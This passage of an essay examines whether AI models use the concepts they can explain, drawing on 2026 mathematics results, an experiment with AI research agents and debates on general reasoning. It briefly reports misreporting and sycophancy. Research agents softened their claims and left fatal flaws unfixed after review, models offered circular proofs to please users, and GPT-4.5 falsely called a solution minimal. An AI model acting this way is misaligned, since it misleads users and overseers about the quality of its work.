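Some AI forecasters think that the way developers train models explains much of the remaining difference. After pretraining, a model practises on a very large number of short tasks, such as puzzles, questions and bugs in programs. After its release, someone asks it to carry out a research project or rebuild a video game. These tasks may require it to learn and adapt over several days, which it has never had to do before. On this view, the model fails because it lacks practice, and training on longer and more varied tasks should reduce these failures.

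Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accepts that the training is short but doubts that this is the main reason people do better. He imagines people educated entirely through varied, difficult projects of about eight hours each. He thinks they would probably succeed at projects lasting a year. They would struggle at first but learn from the project as they went. Models have the same opportunity but, in his view, learn too little from it.

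A defender of the first view, who had taught philosophy at a university, replied that students who had only written three-paragraph essays struggled with long papers that required serious reading and thought. The defender added that people who do research well have usually completed a few projects of similar length. Both sides accept that people need only a few such examples, so they disagree mostly about whether people have a special talent for long projects or simply learn everything from fewer examples than models do.

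Greenblatt also thinks that models are relatively better at adapting quickly to something new than at learning efficiently over a longer period. The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view well. Astra needed less experience than most people to learn a short game, so models don't always learn inefficiently from experience. The games provide no evidence about learning over weeks.

Long tasks can also go wrong simply because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete five steps without a mistake in 77 per cent of attempts, but 50 steps in only 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 50 steps in 61 per cent of attempts. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so their decline is less steep. Still, a model could fail at most long projects and succeed at most short ones even if it learnt equally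 well from both.

If models do need far more examples than people, developers might still supply them by automatically turning each new job into training problems. For the wholesale firm, they would have to generate thousands of realistic emails, a minority of them about soft orders, and check each forecast reliably. Software can't yet do this for most kinds of work. Until it can, the model will depend on its prompt or the notes it has saved.

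## What do successes on research problems show about how models use concepts?

The best evidence that models can use concepts well comes from mathematics, where they have solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. To solve an open problem, a model has to work out which ideas to use without being told, and those ideas may come from another field and need adapting. A solution therefore seems to meet the fourth and fifth demands at a level that few people reach.

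FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematical problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the corrected version of its hardest part, Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Having those solutions can't explain the score, because Astra must also have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch kept back. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 55 per cent of those problems and 25 per cent of the ones OpenAI had.

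Tier 4 problems have known answers, however, so the solver can be confident that existing mathematics is enough. Open problems offer no such assurance.

### Skill, breadth or persistence

If a model solves an open problem because it is skilled at using concepts, its reasoning should lead from some feature of the problem to the right idea, and it should usually succeed again when it starts from scratch. We should also find that people who knew the same ideas had failed to put them together.

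Breadth of knowledge could also explain a success. A question may be easy to settle for anyone who knows two particular results, even if no one person knows both. The solution should then use those results in standard ways, and a group of experts who knew both should find it without much trouble. An extreme example is from October 2025, when GPT-5 was said to have solved ten open problems. It had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

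Or the model might make a great many attempts and keep one that passes a reliable check. If so, it should rarely succeed on any single attempt, as in the pass@*k* experiments, and it should do much worse where nothing can check its work.

### A conjecture about distances

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs is below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and the reactions of nine mathematicians.

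Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more unit distances, but the total still falls short of *n*¹⁺ᵋ for any fixed ε > 0 once *n* is large.

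The grid can also be described algebraically, with the point (*a*, *b*) standing for the complex number *a* + *bi*. The grid points are then the whole numbers of a number system that includes *i*, the square root of −1. Mathematicians call such a system a number field, and its degree measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions. This field has degree 2, and the model replaced it with a sequence of fields of ever higher degree.

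It then needed many numbers of length 1 in each field, because adding one of these to a point moves the point by exactly one unit. For this it used a method similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. In the simplified proof, a suitable prime such as 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors in a field of degree 2*f*. Each pair offers *k* + 1 ways of forming a product, where *k* is a number one can choose, so there are (*k* + 1)ᶠ combinations. These fall into *h* classes, and comparing the members of the largest class gives at least

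(*k* + 1)ᶠ ÷ *h*

different numbers of length 1.

This is useful only if *h* does not grow too fast. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite sequences of fields in which *h* grows slowly enough, and later mathematicians had shown how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of such a sequence.

The whole numbers of each field form a regular lattice in a space with *f* complex coordinates. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which places them in a plane. For fixed numbers *A* and *B*,

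number of points ≤ *A*ᶠ and 2 × number of unit distances ≥ *B*ᶠ.

A large enough *k* makes *B* greater than *A*. The number of unit distances is then at least ½ · *n*^(log *B* ÷ log *A*). The exponent is greater than 1 and stays the same as *f* grows. In the simplified proof it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, has since raised the exponent to 1.014114.

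### What was new in the proof?

Mathematicians had already used these sequences of fields in related areas such as coding theory. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit in this problem. Sawin explains that people were unlikely to try this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take points from a larger and larger region. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and changed the field.

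Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture with fields of limited degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but says that this is intimidating and often fails. Knowing the necessary ideas was therefore not enough for at least one expert. The model's chain of thought also contains a reason to try the idea. It wrote that the best arrangements might need algebra of enormous degree and that this could be a source of counterexamples, then added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." No one had told it to use number theory, so this is good evidence that it can use a concept unprompted.

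Breadth of knowledge also helped. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts behind the commentary would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. But she adds that nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one. Most specialists believed the conjecture, and few people who worked on it knew the relevant number theory.

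Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take *k* bits of information (a different *k* from the one in the proof) and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*.

His hints for this proof begin with looking for a counterexample and generalising the standard construction, and he thinks the full list would be fairly short. The model succeeded without any hints, whereas Gick and Holyoak's students often failed for lack of one. But a short list also makes it easier to succeed by trying many ideas. For example, there are only 1,024 possible ten-bit hints, so a program could try them all. Arul Shankar, who read the chain of thought, says that the model ran quickly through a vast array of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one, which is consistent with both skill and search.

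The proof has been checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version that took two published results as given. Another version also proved the missing background and ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It is not known how many other famous problems OpenAI's models had tried and failed to solve.

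### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) avoids this difficulty by fixing the list of problems first. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures open in August 2026 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

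The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all its attempts at the five problems.

| Conjecture about | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring networks (no. 74) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums (no. 126) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets whose sums all differ (no. 1) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
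| Trees inside networks (no. 548) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Networks that avoid a pattern (no. 571) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. Including the attempts in the table, it succeeded in 14 of 192, or about 7 per cent. If every attempt had the same 7 per cent chance, the probability of six successes in a row on a given problem would be about one in seven million. Repeated luck across whole attempts therefore cannot explain the results for problems 74 and 126, but it may have mattered for problems 548 and 571, which Astra solved only once each. A single attempt could also last many hours and include much trial and error, with Lean catching the mistakes.

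Skill is a better explanation for Astra's success on problem 126. Erdős asked how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers. He and Paul Turán had shown in 1934 that the number grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. Its four proofs seem to use three distinct arguments, all elementary and fairly short. A model that proves a result in several ways using ordinary methods is probably not relying on obscure knowledge.

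The proof for problem 548 is also short. The conjecture dates from 1962 and concerns networks of *n* points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that a network with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must contain every tree with *k* points. Astra counted the ways to list all the points in order and then mark a later point that is joined to the first. A network with *m* lines has exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! of these. If some tree is missing, Astra showed, there can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*! of them. So

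2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!,

which gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Counting the same things in two ways is a familiar technique, and the difficulty was in choosing what to count.

The other models had the same checker and offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers as Astra, so neither a large library nor a reliable checker is enough by itself. But Astra also failed to solve 63 of the 68 problems. Some of these failures may come from the extra work of writing a proof in Lean, since a model could find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

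### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve.

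Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs cover about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics papers. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. A claim with neither a Lean proof nor an expert's review should count as unconfirmed.

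Bloom's list is a partial check on the release, because he chose the problems beforehand and independently of OpenAI. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of his 68 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's release with many of them. The release did much better than Astra, which solved two under the fixed budget, although the two efforts differed in model, budget and method.

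A Lean proof shows that a result is correct but not how the model found it. OpenAI says that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that includes failed attempts, the model is unlikely to have succeeded just by trying many approaches, but if it covers only successful attempts, it reveals little about how much the model searched. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for a few results but not the prompts, so mathematicians can't tell how much guidance it had.

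Some of the papers are also hard to follow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A proof that is hard to follow can still be correct, but explaining an idea to others is part of mastering it.

### Research without a reliable check

Much research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. One question was about the structure of the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer match the kind it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and further credit for experiments.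 Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' early ideas. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents dropped their ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on changes in data tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failures do not show that every method will fail.

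A separate copy of the model, given only the finished paper and a review form, identified this mistake, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". So the model applied the concept when prompted to review a paper, but not unprompted when designing the research. Even after receiving such criticism, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than fixing the problem, although they had more than half of their model credit left.

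The copies that reviewed the drafts are weaker evidence of understanding than this example suggests. They never accepted a draft, so they may have been rejecting drafts regardless of quality, and they listed the fatal objections among many trivial ones. Other failures had little to do with misusing concepts. Both papers broke the page limit, and the agents forgot or ignored instructions about how long to explore. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main problem was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early idea.

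The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. The original authors had spent months on their own papers, and nobody gave human researchers the same questions and six days to answer them. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, found better data for one question, but it used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

These failures fit the view that a reliable check contributes a good deal to the successes in mathematics. A proof that Lean rejects is clearly unfinished, whereas an agent that receives a critical review can soften its claims and submit the paper anyway. However, Kirgis and colleagues did not test Astra, so the difference may come partly from the model. Giving Astra a new unpublished question of the same kind would help to show how much the model matters.

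## What does the gap say about general reasoning?

Some writers on AI draw a larger conclusion from the gap between what models can explain and what they use. They argue that models lack a general ability to reason, and that more training might not give it to them. The argument has three steps:

1. A person who knew everything a leading model knows would do much more with that knowledge than the model does.
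2. The model must therefore lack something general that people have, and not just a few particular facts or skills.
3. Models have already learnt from a large share of everything people have written, so more training of the same kind may not supply what is missing.

General reasoning here means careful step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations, which is close to the definition in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024). That essay describes what looked at the time like good evidence that models could not reason this way. Models did badly at rearranging coloured blocks, scheduling meetings and solving ARC puzzles. When researchers changed the words in the block problems so that familiar examples would help less, even the largest models scored close to zero.

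Much of this evidence soon weakened. The disguised problems used words ungrammatically, and people would have found some versions nearly impossible to understand. A reader found that at least one of the meeting problems seemed to have no solution. Four months later, the essay's author added that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had done much better on the block problems, both disguised and undisguised. The author called this significant evidence for general reasoning. Current models can also solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles.

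The author gave a 75 per cent chance that models would keep improving on blocks and ARC puzzles as they grew. They did improve, although new training methods contributed as well as size. The author also gave a 65 per cent chance that models of the current kind, with tools, would eventually do original AI research. That is still unsettled, since reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment rejected both papers that agents wrote.

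### A person who had read everything

Nobody can test the first step directly, because no person knows as much as a model. Even people who disagree about the conclusion often accept this step. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written exchange between two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks what someone with a human mind and all of a model's abilities could do. His opponent, Abram Demski, agrees that such a person would be an expert in many fields and could also bring them together.

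But what this imaginary person could do may depend on how they acquired the knowledge. If they had spent thousands of years studying every subject, solving problems and making mistakes, they would no doubt be formidable. They might be more like Whitehead's pupils with their inert ideas if they had simply woken up one morning with every textbook memorised, or like the students who remembered the fortress story and still could not solve the tumour problem. If we are imagining the person who studied for thousands of years, part of their advantage over a model comes from practice.

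Knowing more also makes the right connection harder to find. Someone who knows *n* concepts could compare *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 concepts but almost 50 million for 10,000. Most of these pairs have no useful connection, so broad knowledge helps only someone who can tell which pairs are worth examining.

John Wentworth, in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things", What Do I Mean By That?*, uses an analogy to describe what a model might be failing to do. Suppose someone photographs small pieces of a world map and puts the pictures in a bag. A person who found the bag would assemble the pictures into a single map. Wentworth suggests that a model can join three or four of them to answer a question but never has the whole map. It would not think of continental drift or notice if the pictures could not all fit together.

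Wentworth has seen something similar in mathematical proofs, where models define a symbol to mean one thing and later use it to mean another. When he writes a proof, he tries to start with an overall picture of why the claim is true. That keeps the details consistent, because they all describe the same picture. He says he thinks all this in his more sceptical moods, and is not certain of it.

Several readers replied that people are inconsistent too. One had believed of a strategy game both that a unit of food was worth about as much as a unit of industry and that the same percentage increase in either was worth about the same. At typical levels, an extra 10 per cent meant about five units of industry but only half a unit of food, so the two beliefs could not both be right. The player took dozens of hours to notice. Another reader pointed out that millions of people must have looked at good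 maps without thinking of continental drift, although a third remembered wondering as a child whether the continents had moved.

Models may also look worse than they are because users restart them so often. If two people had the same debate 100 times and only one remembered the earlier rounds, the other would seem shallow, however well they understood the subject.

The experiments on training give Wentworth's account mixed support. A model that can answer "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" but not "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" seems to have a picture that it cannot connect to the rest. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with City 50337, however, was almost literally a test of assembling a map. The model passed, although it already had a map of the known cities and only had to place a new point on it.

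One of Wentworth's readers proposed a more direct test. The experimenter takes two proofs that use the same variable names, shuffles their sentences together and asks the model to reconstruct both. If each proof has ten sentences, there are 92,378 ways to divide them into two groups of ten, even before ordering them, so guessing would almost certainly fail. A model that could only match a few sentences at a time should produce two mixed-up proofs. The test would work best with proofs in which many sentences could plausibly follow a sentence from either proof. People would need to take it too, since they also lose track of long arguments.

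Nobody in the discussion reports running this test. Wentworth expected larger models to assemble larger consistent pieces, although he thought they were improving painfully slowly. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has written proofs of open conjectures in Lean, which rejects a proof if a symbol's meaning changes halfway through. At least with a checker to point out mistakes, the best models can now keep a long argument consistent.

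### Copied ideas and ideas of one's own

Even if a person would do more with the same knowledge, the model need not lack one general thing. Benson-Tilsen thinks it does lack one, and suggests that people form most of their ideas for themselves, whereas models mostly copy them. In his view, a child learns to think about chairs largely independently of other people and then attaches the word "chair" to the concept. He calls ideas formed this way "originary". They need not be new, because someone can independently reinvent an old idea.

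He argues that text is a poor way to teach this ability. Mathematicians publish their proofs, but they rarely write down the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small judgements that made them give up one approach and try another. A model that learns to predict proofs is therefore trained on very little of the process of discovering them.

Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because the model makes its own false starts and learns from the attempts that succeed. Benson-Tilsen would probably reply that these attempts are short and their results are easy to check. He points out that evolution could favour a small change to the brain that helped only after 20 years of thinking. AI researchers get most of their feedback from brief tasks, so he expects them to produce systems that are very good at some things and strangely weak at others.

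The distinction between copied and originary ideas does not match the gap very well. The wholesale manager learned the concept of a sunk cost from a course, as most people who know the term did. By Benson-Tilsen's definition, she could still have formed her own grasp of it, perhaps by working through examples until it made sense. That sounds much like the practice that turns facts into skills in Anderson's theory. Models lack some of this practice, but it is not obvious that they could never have it.

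Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about the City 50337 study. Demski takes it as evidence that models can form a few concepts inductively. Benson-Tilsen objects that the model only attached a new name to a concept it already had. He is right about the city, because the model already knew a great deal about Paris. His objection is weaker for the tasks in which models worked out the definition of an unnamed mathematical function, although they built it from familiar operations.

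Demski worries that people may keep redefining creativity as whatever models cannot yet do. But Benson-Tilsen did make some predictions. He thought that in the next few years models probably would not do insightful science on their own, or invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as mathematicians' own. He also doubted that a new model could match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less.

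The mathematical results of 2026, most clearly the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, cast doubt on the prediction about insightful science. The prediction about concepts has held up better, since both that disproof and Astra's proof about trees relied on methods that mathematicians already had. Solving a problem with existing concepts is different from inventing concepts that other people then want to use. None of these results tests the prediction about training data.

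Demski uses "the deductive closure of human knowledge" to mean what a system could achieve by combining existing knowledge in every possible way. He thinks this limit would be very high, even for a system with no creativity in Benson-Tilsen's sense. The recent proofs suggest that he was right about this, at least in mathematics.

### Four other explanations

Demski accepts that models often fail when they have to apply knowledge in a new way. He has used them as interactive textbooks in long conversations about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and found no flaws in their explanations. But when he asked a question slightly different from those in textbooks, the model made basic mistakes. He compares the models to students who have memorised the textbook but done none of the exercises.

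A related problem arose when he asked the models to prove new theorems. They usually produced an argument that looked plausible but relied at some point on the very claim to be proved. In his experience, newer models still made such errors, which were only harder to spot. He suggests four possible causes, which lead to different predictions.

The first is that training rewards answers that please the user. A model asked for a proof will supply one, even when it would be better to say that it can't find one. It may be able to recognise a valid step but still argue for the conclusion the user wanted. If so, it should find the same mistakes when asked to criticise. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a separate copy of the model did identify the fallacy that had ruined the agent's paper.

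Models may also answer too quickly, since knowledgeable people in their training text usually seem to know the answer at once. Reasoning first can help a lot, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li's model, which could compare facts about two people only after writing them down. But in the tests with unfamiliar manuals and laws, more reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly. Demski had not yet tried his category theory questions on a reasoning model.

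The gap may also be due to model size. Larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data, so Demski wonders whether the models of 2025 were like a parrot that had read the whole internet, fluent but with too small a brain to generalise well. If so, the mistakes should become less common as models grow. This is hard to check because developers usually change the training methods at the same time.

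The last possibility, and the closest to Benson-Tilsen's view, is that models are good at interpolation (handling cases that lie between the examples they have seen) and bad at extrapolation (handling cases beyond them). If so, they should keep failing at problems that are truly unlike their training material. Astra's success at the private games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against a strong version of this view, unless its developers had trained it on many similar games.

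Of these possible causes of the gap, only weak extrapolation would give much support to the second step of the argument. A habit of pleasing people or a lack of time to think can affect many kinds of task without being a lack of general reasoning. The evidence for these causes comes from different models and tasks, so more than one could contribute.

Demski predicted that by 2027 models would do many of the things that make a good doctoral student interesting. He said he would expect progress to take significantly longer if they still played games worse than a child at the end of 2025. They were still poor at unfamiliar games then, since even the best models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. But by September such games were no longer hard for models, so the March scores were a poor guide to how long the difficulty would last.

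During the exchange, Demski lowered his estimate of the chance of superhuman AI before 2030 from about 50 per cent to about 30. Benson-Tilsen put the chance at 1 per cent or less. Their disagreement about the gap explains only part of the difference between their estimates. Demski also thinks that models could speed up AI research just by combining existing ideas and writing the code, while Benson-Tilsen thinks that the important ideas would still come slowly.

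### Failures that should not happen

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025), Kaj Sotala collects simple tasks that models fail, which is surprising given everything else they can do. Developers could easily train a model to do any one of these tasks, but he considers that beside the point. He argues that if all the training a model has already had does not carry over to something so simple, it will not carry over to real novelty either.

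In one of Sotala's examples, six named tiles lie on a three-by-three grid, and the model has to move them into a new arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and tiles vanished from its diagrams and reappeared. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it minimal. But when Sotala began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable search method. He then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote a program that found a 15-move solution. This is a clear case of a model using a concept when prompted but not unprompted.

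There is also a quick way to see that 15 is the minimum. The tiles start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares away from their targets, counting along rows and columns, and each move brings one tile at most one square closer. So any solution needs at least

2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15 moves.

A reader reported that o4-mini-high, a later reasoning model, solved the puzzle on its first attempt. When he asked it to prove that 15 was the minimum, it cited a computer search and did not mention this argument.

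Sotala found similar failures while writing stories with Claude. Claude suggested that two federal agents with police powers should pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, when they could have used their own authority. It also wrote a character in her teens or early twenties as someone with centuries of experience, because most people in her world were very old. When he pointed out the problem with the agents, Claude immediately saw it. He thinks the model applies a familiar pattern without checking whether it makes sense. He admits he does this too, and gives the example of thinking during a power cut that he might as well play a video game until the electricity came back.

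Sotala said in advance that he would not change his mind if a later model passed all his tests, because he expected models to keep failing at other simple things they had not been trained to do. This avoids the mistake of judging general ability by a fixed list of tasks, but it also makes his view hard to refute. If a model succeeds at 99.9 per cent of simple tasks, people who try a million of them will still find about 1,000 failures, some of them very odd. Surprising failures are therefore weak evidence by themselves. We would need to know how common they are, and how often people fail at tasks that are just as easy for them.

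He was at first 70 per cent confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. In the discussion that followed, he realised that a model could learn to keep checking whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail. This habit might prevent many of the mistakes in his examples, because the model could recognise them once someone pointed them out. He lowered his confidence to 30 per cent at most.

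He forecast that models would keep improving on tests, especially in mathematics and programming, without producing many new results or generalising much beyond those areas. He was right about the tests. His prediction of few new results now looks doubtful in mathematics, although he had expected reasoning models to make most of their progress where a program can check the answers. The rejected papers on AI fit his forecast better.

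In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell is mainly concerned with how a model's failures affect our ability to predict the next one. A person's skill at one task is usually a guide to their skill at similar tasks. For example, we can rely on someone who solves research problems in mathematics to do a child's arithmetic homework. This pattern holds less well for models, which is why people call their intelligence jagged.

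She gives the example of a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this. This is the opposite error to missing a concept that applies, because the model uses a detail that is irrelevant to the problem.

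If Mitchell is right, good test results justify less confidence in a model than in a person. She adds that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, because someone has to see how the tasks are related and adapt when circumstances change. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of them.

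Mitchell supports her claim about skills with examples rather than by measuring how closely models' scores on different tests correlate. Her essay is also only a few months old. But one later result fits her claim well. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all of the original ARC puzzles but scores very low on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which test a related ability.

### Is human ability any less uneven?

*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* argues instead that people seem to have general abilities because the world is arranged around them. For most of history only people could do the work, so societies divided it into jobs that suited human memory, working hours and strengths. A model may do badly in such a job because the job does not fit it, rather than because it lacks some core of general ability.

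We easily overlook human weaknesses because they rarely matter in a world that people designed. Most of us would not survive long in the wilderness without tools and knowledge from others. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but which hardly anyone could play in their head. By a model's standards, human reasoning might fail in some very strange places.

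A critic in the comments replied that some measures of ability do not depend on how we design jobs. People can build a gigawatt power station without any help from language models, but language models could not build one without people, even with robots to do the physical work. The essay's author agreed that there is some difference in generality. But people have had thousands of years to develop tools and institutions that make up for their own weaknesses, and have spent only about two years doing the same for agents. The author expects that better software would fix many of the agents' typical failures, such as repeating an action that doesn't work.

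ARC-AGI-3 provides some support for this. Astra did far better with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, which suggests that many of its failures came from the conditions it was working under. But a harness that greatly improved an earlier model's play on one game didn't help it on another. People also designed both harnesses. The critic could say that humans built their own tools and institutions, and that a model would show the same kind of generality only if it could design the harness it needs.

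The gap remains, but this reply weakens the second step of the argument. Failing at tasks that suit people is not enough to show that a model lacks some general ability. To show that, the tasks would also have to be new to the people, and both the people and the model would need tools that suited them.

### More training, or a different kind?

The third step is that more training of the same kind may not help. A common defence of this claim uses psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence (learnt knowledge and patterns) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about a new situation). On this view, models have a lot of crystallised intelligence and much less fluid intelligence. They do well wherever their training data are plentiful, and people who are used to human minds assume that they could do equally well elsewhere.

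The difference between crystallised and fluid intelligence is a matter of degree. A rule that works only for one type of exam question is at the crystallised end, and a method for testing any explanation is much nearer the fluid end, although a model can learn both from data. Demski describes models as mostly crystallised with a little fluid intelligence. Benson-Tilsen sounds much more sceptical but also grants them a tiny amount of fluid intelligence.

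If fluid intelligence improves slowly, models should advance fastest in areas where developers can produce unlimited practice problems and check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. That progress should carry over poorly to long, open-ended tasks with little data. One proponent of this view thinks there is only about a 20 per cent chance that this will seriously slow AI progress relative to the typical forecasts of people who expect rapid change. The same person also cites evidence against the view. For example, models have become much better at chess, although the number of chess games in their training data has probably not changed much.

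The record since then is also mixed. This view would predict the contrast between the mathematical proofs and the rejected AI papers, but not Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, because the games were designed to reward fluid intelligence. A harder test would be a game in which familiar habits do harm, such as a version of chess where controlling the centre is bad. Researchers could also try to remove a concept from a model and see whether the model could work it out again, which would come close to testing whether its ideas can be originary.

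Even if training on text can improve models only so far, developers can change how they train them. Demski cites training on human judgements of answers, which made ChatGPT possible in 2022, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which led to reasoning models in 2024. If a similar advance comes every two years or so, the limits of the current method are weak evidence about what later methods can achieve.

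Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live discussion between the two men, compared this to whack-a-mole. Critics point out weaknesses and developers fix them, but if all the weaknesses have a common source, new ones will keep appearing. Demski replied that this is a serious problem for AI safety, where the first mistake might be fatal, but not for making models more capable, because developers can try as often as they like. Bagiński answered that unlimited attempts would guarantee success only in the long run, whereas Demski was making a claim about the next five years.

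Models' need for data may be easier to reduce than it looks. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the models' design and training on the same text many times, they have matched the language ability of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far below current models. Demski thought the result was good for such small budgets and that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4, but nobody in the exchange knew of an attempt on that scale.

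Poor performance in unfamiliar situations is not a fixed property of language models, which weakens the third step. Inkling 2 Small and Astra are both language models, but Inkling 2 Small can barely play the unfamiliar games that Astra plays better than most people. Some of that difference may come from the harness, and OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to explain the rest.
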